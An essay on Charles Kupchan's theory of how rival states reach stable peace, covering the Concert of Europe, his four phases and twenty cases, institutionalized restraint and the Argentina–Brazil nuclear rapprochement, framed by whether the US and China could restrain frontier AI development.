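# Kupchan's conditions for stable peace among great powers, and whether they allow US–Chinese restraint over frontier AI

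## Concerts, collective security and stable peace

A concert of powers is a small group of great powers that consult regularly and informally, and restrain their own power to keep the peace among themselves. The name comes from the Concert of Europe, which Austria, Britain, France, Prussia and Russia formed after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain's parliament could bring down a ministry while Russia's tsar answered to nobody, and their societies differed just as much. Yet for several decades the five powers passed up chances to gain at one another's expense. Diplomats and scholars have often returned to that record, usually to ask whether powers with different governments and societies can hold back from using a dangerous advantage, and for how long.

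One such advantage today is frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building them. The United States and China lead this work, and each government expects these systems to add to its economic and military strength, so neither wants to fall behind. Both would also suffer if a system escaped its developers' control or helped a third party make a weapon. A government that slows down alone bears all the disadvantages of caution and may hand its rival the lead, so the two governments have reason to discuss restraint with each other as well as internally. An agreement could be as narrow as issue-specific restraint, in which states that remain rivals agree to limit one weapon, technology or practice. A concert covers more issues, and friendship between the two countries would go further still.

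### The Concert of Europe in outline

The Congress of Vienna redrew the map of Europe in 1814 and 1815. After Napoleon returned from exile and lost at Waterloo, Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia concluded a twenty-year alliance in Paris on 20 November 1815 against any new French aggression. Article 6 provided for future meetings of the powers. The historian Dennis Showalter, in his encyclopedia article *Concert of Europe*, calls this provision "little more than a pious exhortation" and describes the Concert as a state of mind as much as a formal organization. It had no charter or staff. The four victors admitted France as the fifth member in 1818.

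The powers met in congresses at Aix-la-Chapelle (1818), Troppau (1820), Laibach (1821) and Verona (1822). After 1822 they gave up regular congresses and met when crises arose, often through their ambassadors. They treated one another as equals, but Showalter describes this as a negative equality, in which any of the five could wreck a general agreement by force or guile, so all five had to consent. Their actual strength differed widely. The historian Paul Schroeder counted Russia and Britain as superpowers, France as a vulnerable great power, Austria as a still more vulnerable one, and Prussia as a power "called great by courtesy only."

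Scholars disagree about when the Concert ended, and the answer affects how much anyone can claim for it. The American political scientist Charles Kupchan puts its collapse after 1848, the year of revolutions across the continent, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' summary of his book *How Enemies Become Friends* (2010). Showalter thinks the system survived 1848 intact because the great powers chose not to exploit their neighbors' troubles; Russia even sent armies to rescue the Austrian monarchy. He attributes the damage to the Crimean War of 1853–56, the first war between great powers in forty years, in which Britain and France fought Russia. Even so, he finds the powers acting together as late as 1912 and 1913, when they kept two Balkan wars from spreading.

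Humphreys (2017), in *Concerts as a Mode of Ordering in World Politics*, reports wide agreement only that the Concert of Europe operated from 1815 to 1848, and much disagreement over extending it to 1914. The restraint therefore lasted 33 years on the strict reading, and just under 40 if the Crimean War marks the end. The longest reading gives almost a century, but it includes both the Crimean War and the wars through which Prussia unified Germany. On that reading, "concert" describes regular conferences more than restraint.

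### One dispute under four arrangements

Writers often confuse the terms "concert," "balance of power," "collective security" and "stable peace." The Belgian crisis of 1830 helps to distinguish them. The Belgians, whom the Vienna settlement had placed under the Dutch king, declared independence that year and secured French support. This alarmed the other powers because French armies had overrun the same territory a generation earlier.

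A *balance of power* is a more or less stable equilibrium that states maintain by combining against any state or alliance that tries to dominate the rest. In a pure balance-of-power system, Britain, Prussia and the others would have counted a French foothold in Belgium as their own loss, and would have armed and allied until France backed down or fought. France might well have stayed out of Belgium, but only because it lacked the means to enter safely. Showalter describes the eighteenth century similarly, as a time when resources were the main limit on rulers' ambitions.

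Europe used a *concert*. The five powers negotiated a series of agreements that gave the Belgians their own state and barred any change to the new arrangement without the approval of all five. France gave up the freedom to act alone in Belgium, and the other powers gave up part of the 1815 territorial settlement, which they had fought a long war to secure. Both concessions are examples of strategic restraint, which means withholding power abroad that a state could use to its own advantage.

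Humphreys tries to separate the essential features of a concert from those peculiar to the nineteenth century. He builds an "ideal type," the sociologist Max Weber's term for a deliberately simplified model against which to compare real cases. His ideal concert is an institution, in the loose sense of shared norms and procedures, among great powers that recognize each other's status and have no government above them. Its purpose is to make war among those powers rarer and less severe. It accommodates some of their competing interests and leaves room for competition over the rest, so each member has to rank its interests and be willing to give ground on the lesser ones. The model does not specify the number of members, their form of government or the format of their meetings.

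*Collective security* is an arrangement in which members commit themselves to act together against an aggressor, including one from their own ranks. Stromberg's *Collective Security* traces the idea to 1914 and its first, rather imperfect, form to the Covenant of the League of Nations in 1919. Membership is meant for all or most states, and the pledge is general. In the Belgian case, members would have had to decide whether the Dutch king, who sent his army back into Belgium in August 1831, was an aggressor or a ruler putting down a revolt in his own kingdom. A concert can negotiate a settlement without deciding that. Under collective security, if members had judged him an aggressor, each would have owed some action against him, whatever its own stake.

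The League's record shows how hard such a general pledge is to keep. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 and Italy invaded Abyssinia in 1935; both were members, and the League stopped neither. The political scientist Earl Ravenal, whom Lagon quotes in *The Illusions of Collective Security*, thought that collective security looks workable mainly just after a great war, while the victors still agree and the losers serve as the obvious aggressors. According to RAND, the American research organization, Woodrow Wilson conceived the League as the antithesis of the Vienna system, whereas Franklin Roosevelt used the Concert as a guide when he designed the United Nations Security Council. The UN is something of a hybrid, with a general promise of security for all and a small group of great powers in charge of carrying it out.

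Under *stable peace*, the fourth arrangement, the Belgian affair would have had no military side. Today, no general staff in London or Berlin worries about a Belgian government friendly to Paris. Had the same conditions held then, the breakup of the Dutch kingdom would still have caused quarrels about debts, trade and river traffic, but nobody would have planned for a war over it.

### The three types of stable peace

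The definition comes from Kupchan (2010), in *How Enemies Become Friends*: a zone of stable peace is a group of "strategically proximate" states among which war has become unthinkable. Strategically proximate means that the states are neighbors or meet in the same theater. Paraguay and Mauritius will never fight, but they have no occasion to, so their peace tells us nothing about how rivals make up. Kupchan looks for observable signs that a relationship has lost its military side:

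- undefended borders, or troops moved away from contested areas
- no war plans against each other
- a calm or even favorable reaction when the other side spends more on defense
- joint political institutions
- evidence that leaders, and eventually publics, regard war between them as extremely remote

These criteria exclude much of what people ordinarily call peace. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly between the late 1940s and the early 1990s, but both kept war plans ready, and Kupchan attributes the absence of direct war to deterrence. Brazil and Argentina last went to war in the 1820s, but he dates their reconciliation to the 1980s. He also excludes most alliances, because states that join forces against a common enemy may become rivals again once that enemy is gone.

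Kupchan distinguishes three types of stable peace, mainly by how the states define their interests and how they see themselves in relation to one another.

| Type | Interests | Identity | What the states agree on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapprochement | Congruent | Compatible | Tacit understandings, kept up by practice |
| Security community | Conjoined | Shared | Rules for their relations, often written down |
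| Union | Unitary | Common | A constitution, with rules for making rules |

In a *rapprochement*, the shallowest of the three, former rivals coexist without seeing each other as a threat. Their interests are "congruent", meaning that each state works out its own and the results happen to fit together. Their identities are compatible in that neither people defines itself by opposition to the other. In a *security community*, the members stay sovereign but have rules for settling disputes and a sense of belonging together. Their interests are "conjoined" because they work them out jointly. In a *union*, the members give up their separate sovereignty and merge into one state with one set of interests.

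Kupchan illustrates the sequence with feudal lords. First they stop plundering each other and live side by side. Then they form a league of fiefdoms and look after their collective welfare. Finally they merge their lands into a single state and give their loyalty to its government. He treats the three as stages along a continuum, though many groups of states stop at the first or second. He concedes in a footnote that a security community, though normally deeper than a rapprochement, can sometimes be shallower and more fragile.

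Even the first stage, rapprochement, requires two states to stop seeing each other as a geopolitical threat, which is much more than two rivals need in order to sign a treaty limiting a weapon.

The Concert of Europe's place in this scheme is contested. Kupchan counts it as a case of stable peace and discusses it alongside the security communities, but concedes that it falls short of his own standard. The five powers had a rules-based order and agreed to settle disputes by negotiation, but "a hint of geopolitical rivalry remained," and war among them was not entirely unthinkable. He makes the same concession about the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). He includes such cases because their members did let down their guard and forgo gains, which is rare enough to deserve study.

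Humphreys distinguishes concerts from security communities differently. In his model, a concert's members still treat war as an option, so a concert is not a security community. They do not need a common identity, and he argues that if they acquired one, the concert would become something else.

The disagreement affects what a concert requires. If a concert is an imperfect form of stable peace, it presumably requires the same conditions, at least in some measure. If it is a separate and more modest arrangement, two powers could run one even if they failed every test for friendship. Humphreys's definition seems to better fit what the five powers did over Belgium, where they bargained as wary rivals, but Kupchan's explains why they kept doing it for a generation.

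### The Kupchans and their proposals

Charles Kupchan is a professor of international affairs at Georgetown University and a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations. Georgetown's profile, *Charles Kupchan*, also lists service on the National Security Council staff under Presidents Clinton and Obama. His brother Clifford worked for the House International Relations Committee and, under Clinton, at the State Department, and is now chairman emeritus of the political-risk firm Eurasia Group, according to CFTNI's *Cliff Kupchan*.

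In 1991 Charles Kupchan and his brother proposed a concert for Europe after the Cold War in "Concerts, Collective Security, and the Future of Europe," published in *International Security*. In March 2021 Kupchan and Richard Haass, then president of the Council on Foreign Relations, published *The New Concert of Powers*, which called for a global concert with China as a member. *A Concert of Powers for a Global Era*, published by Project Syndicate the same month, credited the old Concert with preserving peace for half a century "amid ideological diversity." Kupchan's 2010 book, *How Enemies Become Friends*, dates the Concert's end to 1848, which makes that peace well over a decade shorter. The longer figure makes the case for a new concert look stronger.

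Kupchan still advocates concerts. Another book, *Bringing Order to Anarchy*, which Yale University Press announced for October 2026, proposes a system of concerts as informal steering groups. In a Georgetown University interview, *The global order is breaking down, but what comes next?*, he counts himself among the many professors of diplomacy with "scant exposure" to AI.

In his 2010 book, Kupchan describes a four-phase process through which enemies become friends, and he names three conditions that make the friendship likely to last. The first is institutionalized restraint, meaning domestic checks on rulers such as constitutions, parliaments and courts. The second is compatible social orders, meaning that the two societies are similar enough for closer ties to strengthen the dominant groups in both. The third is cultural commonality, a felt likeness between peoples that comes mainly from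 ethnicity, race and religion.

Nondemocracies can also meet Kupchan's first condition. He holds that "nondemocracies can be reliable contributors to international stability" and that Washington should judge other countries by their statecraft rather than their domestic institutions. On his terms, then, China's one-party rule does not settle whether China and the United States could restrain themselves toward each other.

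## How rivals become friends: Kupchan's four phases

Each of Kupchan's three conditions helps rivals through a particular part of a longer process. Kupchan (2010) divides this process into four phases in *From International Anarchy to International Society*, the main theoretical chapter of his book. In each phase, the states behave differently and learn something different about each other.

| Phase | What the states do | What each judges about the other | Resulting feeling |
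|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral accommodation | One side makes a concession, and the other decides whether to answer it | Intent | Hope |
| Reciprocal restraint | Both sides regularly hold back power | Motivation | Confidence |
| Societal integration | Officials, firms and citizens deal with each other routinely | Character | Trust |
| Narrative generation | Leaders and writers describe the other people as friends or kin | Identity | Solidarity |

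Four terms here describe what each side judges. *Intent* is the reason for a single act, such as pulling troops back from a border. *Motivation* is a state's long-term aims, above all whether it wants security or expansion. *Character* is the values and political system behind those aims. Once a government judges the other side's character favorably, it attributes that side's good behavior to the kind of country it is rather than to passing circumstances. *Identity* is whom each people counts as "us."

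### What happens in each phase

*Unilateral accommodation* begins when a state lacks the resources to meet all the threats it faces. It offers one adversary a concession on an issue both care about, which leaves it open to exploitation. The rivalry continues if the adversary takes advantage or does nothing. If the adversary makes a concession in return, leaders on each side begin to hope that the other could be a partner.

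In the *reciprocal restraint* phase, the two sides make concessions routinely, no longer as gambles. After enough rounds, each side grows confident about the other's long-term aims. A rapprochement needs only self-binding, in which each state regularly restrains its own power, for example by demilitarizing a border or removing trade barriers. Security communities and unions also need co-binding, in which states commit to each other through pacts and common rules.

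In a 2010 talk about the book, Kupchan described some arrangements that make these commitments bearable. When Senegal and Gambia formed a confederation, Senegal gave the much smaller Gambia more than its share of seats in the joint parliament. The five Iroquois tribes kept peace through a Grand Council that worked by consensus, and a tribe with an insoluble grievance sometimes stayed away for a year or two until the quarrel had cooled. Rivals also commonly set aside their hardest disputes until they have settled some easier ones.

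In a "security dilemma," one state's efforts to protect itself make its rival feel less safe, so the rival arms in turn. Many scholars accept that two states can escape this trap if each recognizes that the other means no harm. Kupchan goes further and argues that restraint can reverse the process, with each side taking steps that make the other more secure.

Up to this point, a few leaders handle most of the diplomacy, often quietly, because opponents at home will accuse them of weakness. *Societal integration* brings in bureaucracies, companies, tourists and universities. Civil servants start to defend the new policy in public, as do military officers who welcome having one fewer enemy to plan for. The policy is then more likely to survive a change of government. The two sides now trust each other, which for Kupchan means that each is willing to remain vulnerable even though it still knows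 too little about the other to be sure of it.

In *narrative generation*, the two peoples change how they talk about each other. Politicians, newspapers, teachers and novelists play down old wars and emphasize common ancestry or values, until people in both countries take peace between them for granted.

Institutionalized restraint mainly helps in the first two phases, while compatible social orders matter most once the societies begin to mix. Two rivals with clashing social orders could therefore trade concessions for some time before the clash stopped them. Cultural commonality helps a state choose which enemy to approach and later supplies material for the new narrative. Kupchan finds that failing friendships go through the same steps in reverse, starting with hostile narratives and ending with military competition.

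### Why the first concession has to be costly

A friendly gesture proves little by itself, since an aggressive state can make one too. Kupchan draws on scholars such as Andrew Kydd and Charles Glaser, who distinguish security seekers, which want to keep what they have, from greedy states, which want more power. A government cannot directly observe which type it faces. The political scientist David Edelstein doubts that it can ever learn enough to relax, because leaders are replaced and behavior can change with little warning.

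Kupchan answers that some concessions distinguish the two types. The concession should give up enough that a state planning an attack would refuse to make it. It should also be unambiguous, so that the rival notices it and reads it correctly, and hard to reverse, so that the rival need not fear a trick. Unlike a warm speech, withdrawing from a contested area, destroying fortifications or giving up territory meets these conditions.

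The following example is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose a government puts the chance that its rival merely seeks security at 30%, and the chance that it is greedy at 70%. The rival then makes a concession that 80% of security seekers would make in its position, but only 20% of greedy states. The updated belief comes from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence:

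(0.30 × 0.80) ÷ (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.24 ÷ 0.38 ≈ 63%

One concession has roughly doubled the government's belief that its rival is a security seeker, to 63%. The remaining 37% chance that the rival is greedy fits Kupchan's choice of "hope" for the feeling at this stage. A second concession on the same terms would raise the chance that the rival is a security seeker to about 87%, if it counted as independent evidence. It might not, because a patient aggressor could give up several small things to win a large one later.

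The result depends on how differently the two types behave. If 90% of security seekers and 80% of greedy states would make the same gesture, the belief rises only from 30% to about 33%. Gestures that sacrifice little have this small effect because either type can easily make them. The belief also changes little when a state concedes because it has no choice, and Kupchan uses this point to explain why the stronger side usually moves first. People tend to read a weak state's concession as desperation, whereas a strong state's concession looks optional and is therefore better evidence of what the state wants. The strong state is also in less danger if it misjudges its rival.

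Kupchan illustrates both points with the film *The Hunt for Red October*, in which an American submarine commander deliberately makes a noise that reveals his position to a Soviet submarine. The Soviet captain has good reason to read the act as friendly because it is so dangerous. But the American can take the risk partly because he has the Soviet boat within firing range, and partly because an intelligence officer aboard has persuaded him that the Soviet captain wants to defect. Kupchan thinks governments need a hint like this before they try a risky concession, since conceding to a state bent on conquest would invite attack.

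### Britain and the United States, 1895–1906

Kupchan's main case is the reconciliation of Britain and the United States, which had fought each other in 1775 and 1812 and had come close to war several more times. In 1895 they quarreled over the border between Venezuela and British Guiana. The United States invoked the Monroe Doctrine, its long-standing claim that European powers should not extend their control in the Americas, and demanded arbitration. Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister, refused, and members of Congress talked of war.

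In Kupchan's telling, the cabinet then consulted the Admiralty, which replied that it did not have the ships to fight the United States. Britain also faced the growing power of Germany and Japan, and was heading for war in South Africa. It gave way in 1896, accepting arbitration and, for the first time, recognizing the Monroe Doctrine, according to the Wilson Center's *Book Launch*. Kupchan says London wanted only to reduce its commitments in the Western Hemisphere and had no plan to make the United States a lasting partner.

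The two governments then tested each other on one dispute after another, beginning with distant borders and fishing rights in the Bering Sea. When the United States went to war with Spain in 1898 and took the Philippines and Guam, Britain was the only country that supported it. Burton's *Theodore Roosevelt and the Special Relationship with Britain* describes how this support confirmed the value of British friendship for Roosevelt, who became president three years later. They settled the hardest questions last. *Surrendering supremacy in the Western Hemisphere Anglo-American relations, 1895-1905* traces the friendship to the Hay–Pauncefote Treaty of 1901, which secured the American right to build a canal between the Atlantic and Pacific, and to the settlement of the Alaskan boundary in 1903.

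From 1898 the British cabinet also began to involve the public. Until then it had concealed some of its actions, including the Royal Navy's withdrawal from the western Atlantic, because it expected an outcry in Parliament. Business people founded an Anglo-American chamber of commerce, new shipping lines opened, and magazines and theaters took up the theme of friendship. Commentators who had treated the other country as an enemy now wrote of cousins and of the "Anglo-Saxon" race. By 1902 or 1903, Roosevelt was describing war with Britain as something like fratricide.

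By 1904 Britain was also dropping its plans for a war with the United States, even though the Americans were rapidly expanding their navy. The last regular British troops left Canada in 1906. Kupchan looks for such changes as signs of stable peace, and these came within about eleven years of a serious war scare.

The phases overlapped. The canal and Alaska settlements belong to the phase of reciprocal restraint, but they came after 1898, when Kupchan already sees the two societies drawing together. Burton describes some of Roosevelt's first years in office as stormy because of these disputes. The two governments were still bargaining hard while newspapers wrote about kinship.

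It is also uncertain how much the talk of kinship contributed. The political scientist Stacie Goddard, reviewing the book in *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 4* (Taliaferro, Anderson and colleagues, 2012), thinks that British overstretch explains the outcome and that the rhetoric of Anglo-Saxon brotherhood may only have helped to justify the retreat at home. The dates support her on the opening concession, since Britain gave way before the new language spread. Narrative could still help to explain why the friendship lasted. Kupchan cites Janice Bially Mattern's work on the Suez Crisis, in which British and American leaders relied on the language of a common identity to hold the relationship together when their interests diverged.

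### What starts the process

Many pairs of states that meet the three conditions never reconcile, so something else must set them moving. Kupchan identifies three triggers:

- *Geopolitical necessity.* A state faces threats that it cannot handle with its own resources, as Britain did in the 1890s.
- *A preponderant state.* The strongest power in the region is willing to hold back. If it stays confrontational, its neighbors tend to combine against it. He finds this trigger often but not always.
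- *Policy entrepreneurs.* Some leaders accept the political danger of conciliating an enemy. They often appear after a war, a revolution or a change of regime, as in Indonesia, where General Suharto replaced Sukarno and ended the confrontation with Malaysia.

Necessity is the hardest of these to define. In Brazil the pressure was domestic, as moderate officers wanted calmer relations with Argentina in order to weaken hardliners in the security services. Goddard complains that the idea is so broad that it nearly amounts to saying states make friends when it suits them. Kupchan accepts that necessity takes different forms. At the Wilson Center's launch of the book, Martha Finnemore asked how leaders know when conciliation has become necessary. British leaders learned this from the Admiralty's count of ships, but few governments have such clear evidence.

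Kupchan deliberately leaves trade off the list of triggers. Karl Deutsch, whose 1957 study of the North Atlantic shaped this field, thought that growing communication and commerce gradually produced peace. Kupchan thinks diplomacy comes first. In his account, trade can grow while two states remain rivals, and it helps to reconcile them only after political restraint has begun. He went further in his 2010 talk, saying that commercial integration "doesn't matter" and that in many of his cases it fell while peace advanced. The chapter's version is easier to defend because it gives trade a role later in the process. Nicholson, a retired American diplomat who reviewed the book, adds that economic ties do not prevent a later political breakdown and usually unravel with it.

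Western Europe is the difficult case for this claim. France and West Germany began their reconciliation by pooling coal and steel, so trade seems to have come before politics. Kupchan replies that the companies hated the scheme and that politicians forced it on them for geopolitical reasons. Greg Anderson, another reviewer in the 2012 roundtable, objects that Jean Monnet, the scheme's architect, saw economic integration as the path to political union. Both accounts could be right about the motive, which was political in either case. But if the concession was itself economic integration, diplomacy and trade began together, and Kupchan's sequence is less clear than he suggests.

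### The twenty cases

Kupchan built his theory from twenty historical cases, running from a Swiss alliance of 1291 to the present. He included failures as well as successes to compare the conditions in each. He also chose cases that differ in region, period, form of government, social order and culture.

| Type | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Rapprochement | Britain–United States; Norway–Sweden; Argentina–Brazil | Britain–Japan; China–Soviet Union |
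| Security community | Concert of Europe to 1848; European Community; ASEAN | Concert of Europe after 1848; Gulf Cooperation Council |
| Union | Switzerland; Iroquois Confederation; United Arab Emirates; United States (1789); Italy; Germany | Egypt–Syria; Senegal–Gambia; United States (1861); Singapore–Malaysia |

That makes twelve successes and eight failures, although Kupchan said in a 2010 talk that half the cases were failures. The Concert of Europe and the United States each appear twice, once for their formation and once for their breakdown.

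Kupchan left out peace that came through conquest and occupation. American friendship with Germany and Japan after 1945 does not count, because the victor rebuilt the defeated governments and he wanted to know how states reconcile without that. He also excluded the union of England with its neighbors, because England imposed much of it by force. He kept the unifications of Italy and Germany, reasoning that most of the fighting was against outsiders and that the final steps toward union generally came through negotiation. Goddard questions this, pointing to many histories that present German unification as Prussian coercion.

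The opening chapter, which appears in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Excerpt*, explains why only the Anglo-American case gets a full chapter. Kupchan chose breadth over depth elsewhere, but he thinks the largest change in any relationship occurs between open rivalry and rapprochement, and he wanted to examine one such change closely. He admits that this risks giving a single case too much weight. The risk seems considerable, because he also calls the Anglo-American case the only peaceful hegemonic transition on record, meaning the only time one leading power has given way to another without war.

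### Objections to the design

The political scientist Seva Gunitsky argues that the most important failures are missing from the study. The failures Kupchan includes are relationships that began and then stalled or collapsed. Gunitsky asks how many concessions led straight to war, and how many rivals never attempted peace. Suppose, to use invented numbers again, that all twelve successes began with a concession and that a hundred other concessions led nowhere or were followed by an attack. The success rate would then be about 11%, but the twelve cases would look the same. Kupchan's evidence can therefore show how reconciliation went when it worked, but a government considering the first move can't use it to estimate the odds of success.

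Gunitsky also finds a tension in the account of who moves first. The conceding state must be weak enough to need a friend, yet strong enough that its concession does not look like surrender. He allows that this could happen in a short window, when leaders know of their own weakness before other governments do. A state could also meet both requirements if it were stronger than any one rival but too weak to face all of them together. Britain in 1896, with a worldwide empire and too many commitments, roughly fits this description. But the Admiralty advised that Britain could not fight even the United States at that moment. If the Americans had known this, they would have had less reason to see the decision to arbitrate as a sign of goodwill. Gunitsky adds that the successful security communities in the book, including the Concert of Europe, did not begin with a unilateral concession.

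Goddard mainly objects to Kupchan placing rapprochement, security community and union on a single scale. She doubts that German unification was just a deeper version of the peace between Argentina and Brazil, or that the failed union of Senegal and Gambia should be grouped with the failed friendship of Britain and Japan. Self-binding and co-binding may also be separate processes that lead to different kinds of peace. A theory that covers so many outcomes needs many variables, and she finds it increasingly hard to imagine a case that would not fit it.

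In his reply, Kupchan conceded that the theory is less economical than one might like and does not fully explain why some states move from rapprochement to closer forms of peace. He defended the range of cases, saying he had started from a problem rather than a theory and that the cases show "striking similarity across time, space, and culture." He dismissed Gunitsky's review as resting on three of the twenty cases. That answers part of the criticism, but he did not address the uncounted concessions, an issue that applies to all twenty cases.

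## Institutionalized restraint

Kupchan's first condition for stable peace is institutionalized restraint, his term for domestic checks on rulers. These checks bear on a government's uncertainty about how its rival will act in the future. When a rival's leaders make a concession that requires sacrifice, the government learns something about them, but less about what they will do when their circumstances improve, or about their successors.

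### Checks at home and restraint abroad

Institutionalized restraint is a feature of a state's government, whereas strategic restraint is how the state behaves abroad. Either can exist without the other. Britain and France, for example, had powerful parliaments in the late nineteenth century but still conquered much of Africa. Institutionalized restraint also differs from democracy, which lets citizens choose their rulers. A monarchy whose constitution and independent courts check its ruler can meet the condition even if very few people can vote.

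Kupchan calls strategic restraint necessary for stable peace, so a single pair of states that became friends while exploiting each other would refute that claim. He calls institutionalized restraint only facilitating, meaning that governments with domestic checks on their power reconcile more easily, and no single case could refute that. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 6 out of 10 pairs of rivals with checks reconcile, and 3 out of 10 pairs without them. Checks would then double the chance of success, even though a third of the reconciliations happened without them.

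Kupchan's claim that mutual restraint is necessary for reconciliation is close to true by definition, because regular mutual restraint is already one of his four phases. His claim that institutionalized restraint facilitates reconciliation is more informative, but testing it requires success rates that his selected cases can't provide. He also blurs the distinction between necessary and facilitating conditions when he lists the absence of institutionalized restraint among the causes of failed friendships. If rivals can become friends without domestic checks, the lack of those checks doesn't by itself explain why friendships collapse.

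### What checks tell a rival

Kupchan names four ways domestic checks help. He describes them mainly as strengths of liberal democracies, though other governments can have them to a lesser degree.

*Power-checking bodies* make it harder for one leader to seize a sudden opportunity. If a rival pulls its troops back from a border, several people on the other side would have to agree to exploit the withdrawal. Kupchan also argues that leaders in the habit of following rules at home are more likely to favor rules among states. But the same bodies can block a friendly policy. In 1897, a year after Britain gave way over Venezuela, the US Senate rejected a general arbitration treaty that the two governments had just negotiated.

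*Transparency* gives a rival more evidence of a government's motives than a concession alone. Elections, legislative debates and newspapers expose the reasons for a policy, so foreigners can judge whether a government wants a quiet border or only time to rearm. But Kupchan thinks domestic checks matter most in the first two phases, which is also when leaders avoid publicity. For example, public debate could hardly have revealed the motives behind Britain's naval withdrawal while the cabinet was concealing it.

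*Credible commitments* are promises that a leader would suffer for breaking. Voters may punish an elected leader who goes back on a declared policy, for example. Such commitments matter most to the weaker side, which has to worry that a much larger partner will absorb it once it lowers its guard.

*Policy adaptability* helps leaders survive the domestic fight over concessions, which Kupchan describes as a contest between "the politics of accommodation" and "the politics of humiliation." Elected leaders have less need for a foreign enemy to justify their rule. They can present a concession as an opportunity, argue for it openly and recruit groups that would gain from it. Kupchan also thinks that pluralism makes it harder for entrenched opponents to veto a new policy.

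These advantages partly conflict. A legislature that restrains a leader may also veto conciliation, and a government that can quickly turn conciliatory may turn hostile after the next election. The advantages could be compatible if democracies can change course but rarely do so in secret, so their rivals get some warning. Most of the benefit would then come from transparency.

### How this differs from the democratic peace

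The democratic peace thesis holds that liberal democracies do not go to war with each other. Scholars trace it to Immanuel Kant's essay *Perpetual Peace*, and Kupchan accepts the pattern as one of the better-supported findings in his field. But he wants to explain more than the absence of war, since democracies can remain geopolitical rivals, as he says Greece and Turkey did.

In some versions of democratic peace theory, democracies trust each other because they recognize each other as the same kind of state. Kupchan instead attributes their advantage to what democratic institutions can do, such as reveal motives and make promises harder to break. His argument therefore also applies when only one of the two states is a democracy. An autocrat could take some reassurance from a rival's parliament without having one himself, although the rival would get less reassurance in return.

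Stephen Rock, in a 1989 book on great-power reconciliation, thought it possible only between states with similar political systems and ideologies. Kupchan rejects this. He counts five of his twelve successes as cases of stable peace without liberal democracy: the Concert of Europe, ASEAN, the Iroquois Confederation, the United Arab Emirates and unified Germany. He also warns that democratization can endanger peace by encouraging nationalism, so a democratizing state may be a worse partner than a settled autocracy.

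Some of these governments had constitutional limits of another kind. The Iroquois tribes carried their local traditions of consensus into the institutions of their union. Piedmont and Prussia, which led the unification of Italy and Germany, adopted constitutions after the revolutions of 1848. Kupchan argues that these constitutions reassured weaker neighbors, which could expect to merge by consent and keep a say in their own affairs.

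Prussia is a weak example of institutionalized restraint. Its constitution was in force from 1862 to 1866, yet Otto von Bismarck governed in those years without a budget approved by parliament, and in 1866 Prussia annexed Hanover and several other German states that had sided with Austria. The constitution may have reassured some southern Germans later, but it did not stop Prussia from using its power against its neighbors. The Iroquois support the argument better, because the same practice of consent limited leaders within each tribe and between tribes.

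### Brazil and Argentina

Kupchan also lists states that exercised restraint abroad without such restraint at home. They include the three eastern monarchies of 1815, the Soviet Union and China in the 1950s, Indonesia in 1966 and Brazil in 1979. Brazil is the most useful example because its reconciliation with Argentina began under two military governments, continued under elected ones and extended to nuclear technology.

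Argentina and Brazil had been rivals for most of their history. Their worst quarrel in the 1970s was over the water of the Paraná River, where Brazil and Paraguay were building the huge Itaipu dam upstream of Corpus, where Argentina planned its own dam. *False Start on the Road to Mercosur* examines an attempt at reconciliation that failed in 1972, when generals also ruled both countries.

The next attempt succeeded. Moderate officers in Brazil wanted to conciliate Argentina because of their contest with hardliners, which was still under way when General João Figueiredo became president in March 1979. Argentina's junta had come close to war with Chile a few months earlier, so it too stood to benefit from a quieter border. In October the two governments and Paraguay agreed on a water level for Corpus and on how many turbines Itaipu could run at once. Figueiredo visited Buenos Aires in May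 1980, and the two governments signed an agreement on nuclear cooperation.

Argentina and Brazil had both refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they considered unfair. Both claimed a right to "peaceful nuclear explosions" for purposes such as digging canals, although a device that can do this is also a bomb. Their diplomats had cooperated on nuclear questions at the United Nations since the 1950s. *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* (Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler, 2015) contains the recollections of negotiators from both sides. Roberto Ornstein, of Argentina's nuclear energy commission, recalled that when the dispute over the Itaipu dam was blocking progress, diplomats looked for agreement in other fields, such as nuclear energy.

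In November 1983, weeks before Argentina returned to civilian rule, its government announced that it could enrich uranium, a process that can produce either reactor fuel or material for a weapon. Reynaldo Bignone, the last military president, had written to Figueiredo beforehand so that Brazil would not learn of it from the press. Raúl Alfonsín then took office in Argentina. In 1985, José Sarney became Brazil's first civilian president in two decades, and that November he and Alfonsín issued a joint declaration on nuclear policy.

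A harder test followed in 1986, when a Brazilian newspaper reported that the air force had drilled shafts for nuclear tests at Cachimbo, in the Amazon. According to Americas Quarterly (2015), the Argentines were surprised and said so. Brazil quickly replied that the shafts were for nuclear waste, like repositories Argentina had built in Patagonia. The two presidents later visited each other's enrichment plants. In 1990 Sarney's successor, Fernando Collor, closed the Cachimbo site in front of the cameras, and his government disclosed that the armed forces had secretly been working toward a bomb. Brazil's 1986 explanation had therefore been misleading, whether or not Sarney knew it.

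In July 1991 Argentina and Brazil agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes, gave up "peaceful" nuclear explosions and created the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). The agency sends each country's inspectors to check the other's plants. An agreement in December 1991 also brought in the International Atomic Energy Agency. *Claves históricas de la identidad nuclear argentino-brasileña* (Mallea, 2025) describes the result as a strategic alliance in the atomic field.

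Accounts of the case disagree about who deserves the credit. Stuenkel (2015), in *How Brazil and Argentina overcame their nuclear rivalry*, dates the end of the rivalry to the 1980s and emphasizes secret negotiations and trust-building. The Wilson Center describes a "leap of faith" by Sarney and Alfonsín in response to crises over the dam, Argentina's enrichment and the Cachimbo shafts. But the generals had settled the dam dispute in 1979, and Argentina announced its enrichment before either man was president. According to the Wilson Center, Nicholas Wheeler, who co-edited the negotiators' recollections, sees the case as evidence that leaders build trust by meeting face to face. If he is right, much of the trust was in individuals, and domestic institutions contributed less.

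Argentina and Brazil may also have had little nuclear rivalry to overcome. The University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012) concluded that their political rivalry never developed into a nuclear one. If so, the two governments did not have to stop an arms race, and the case is weaker evidence that rivals can give up a weapon they are racing to build. The disclosures of 1990 count somewhat against that conclusion, since they showed that parts of Brazil's armed forces wanted to keep the option of a bomb.

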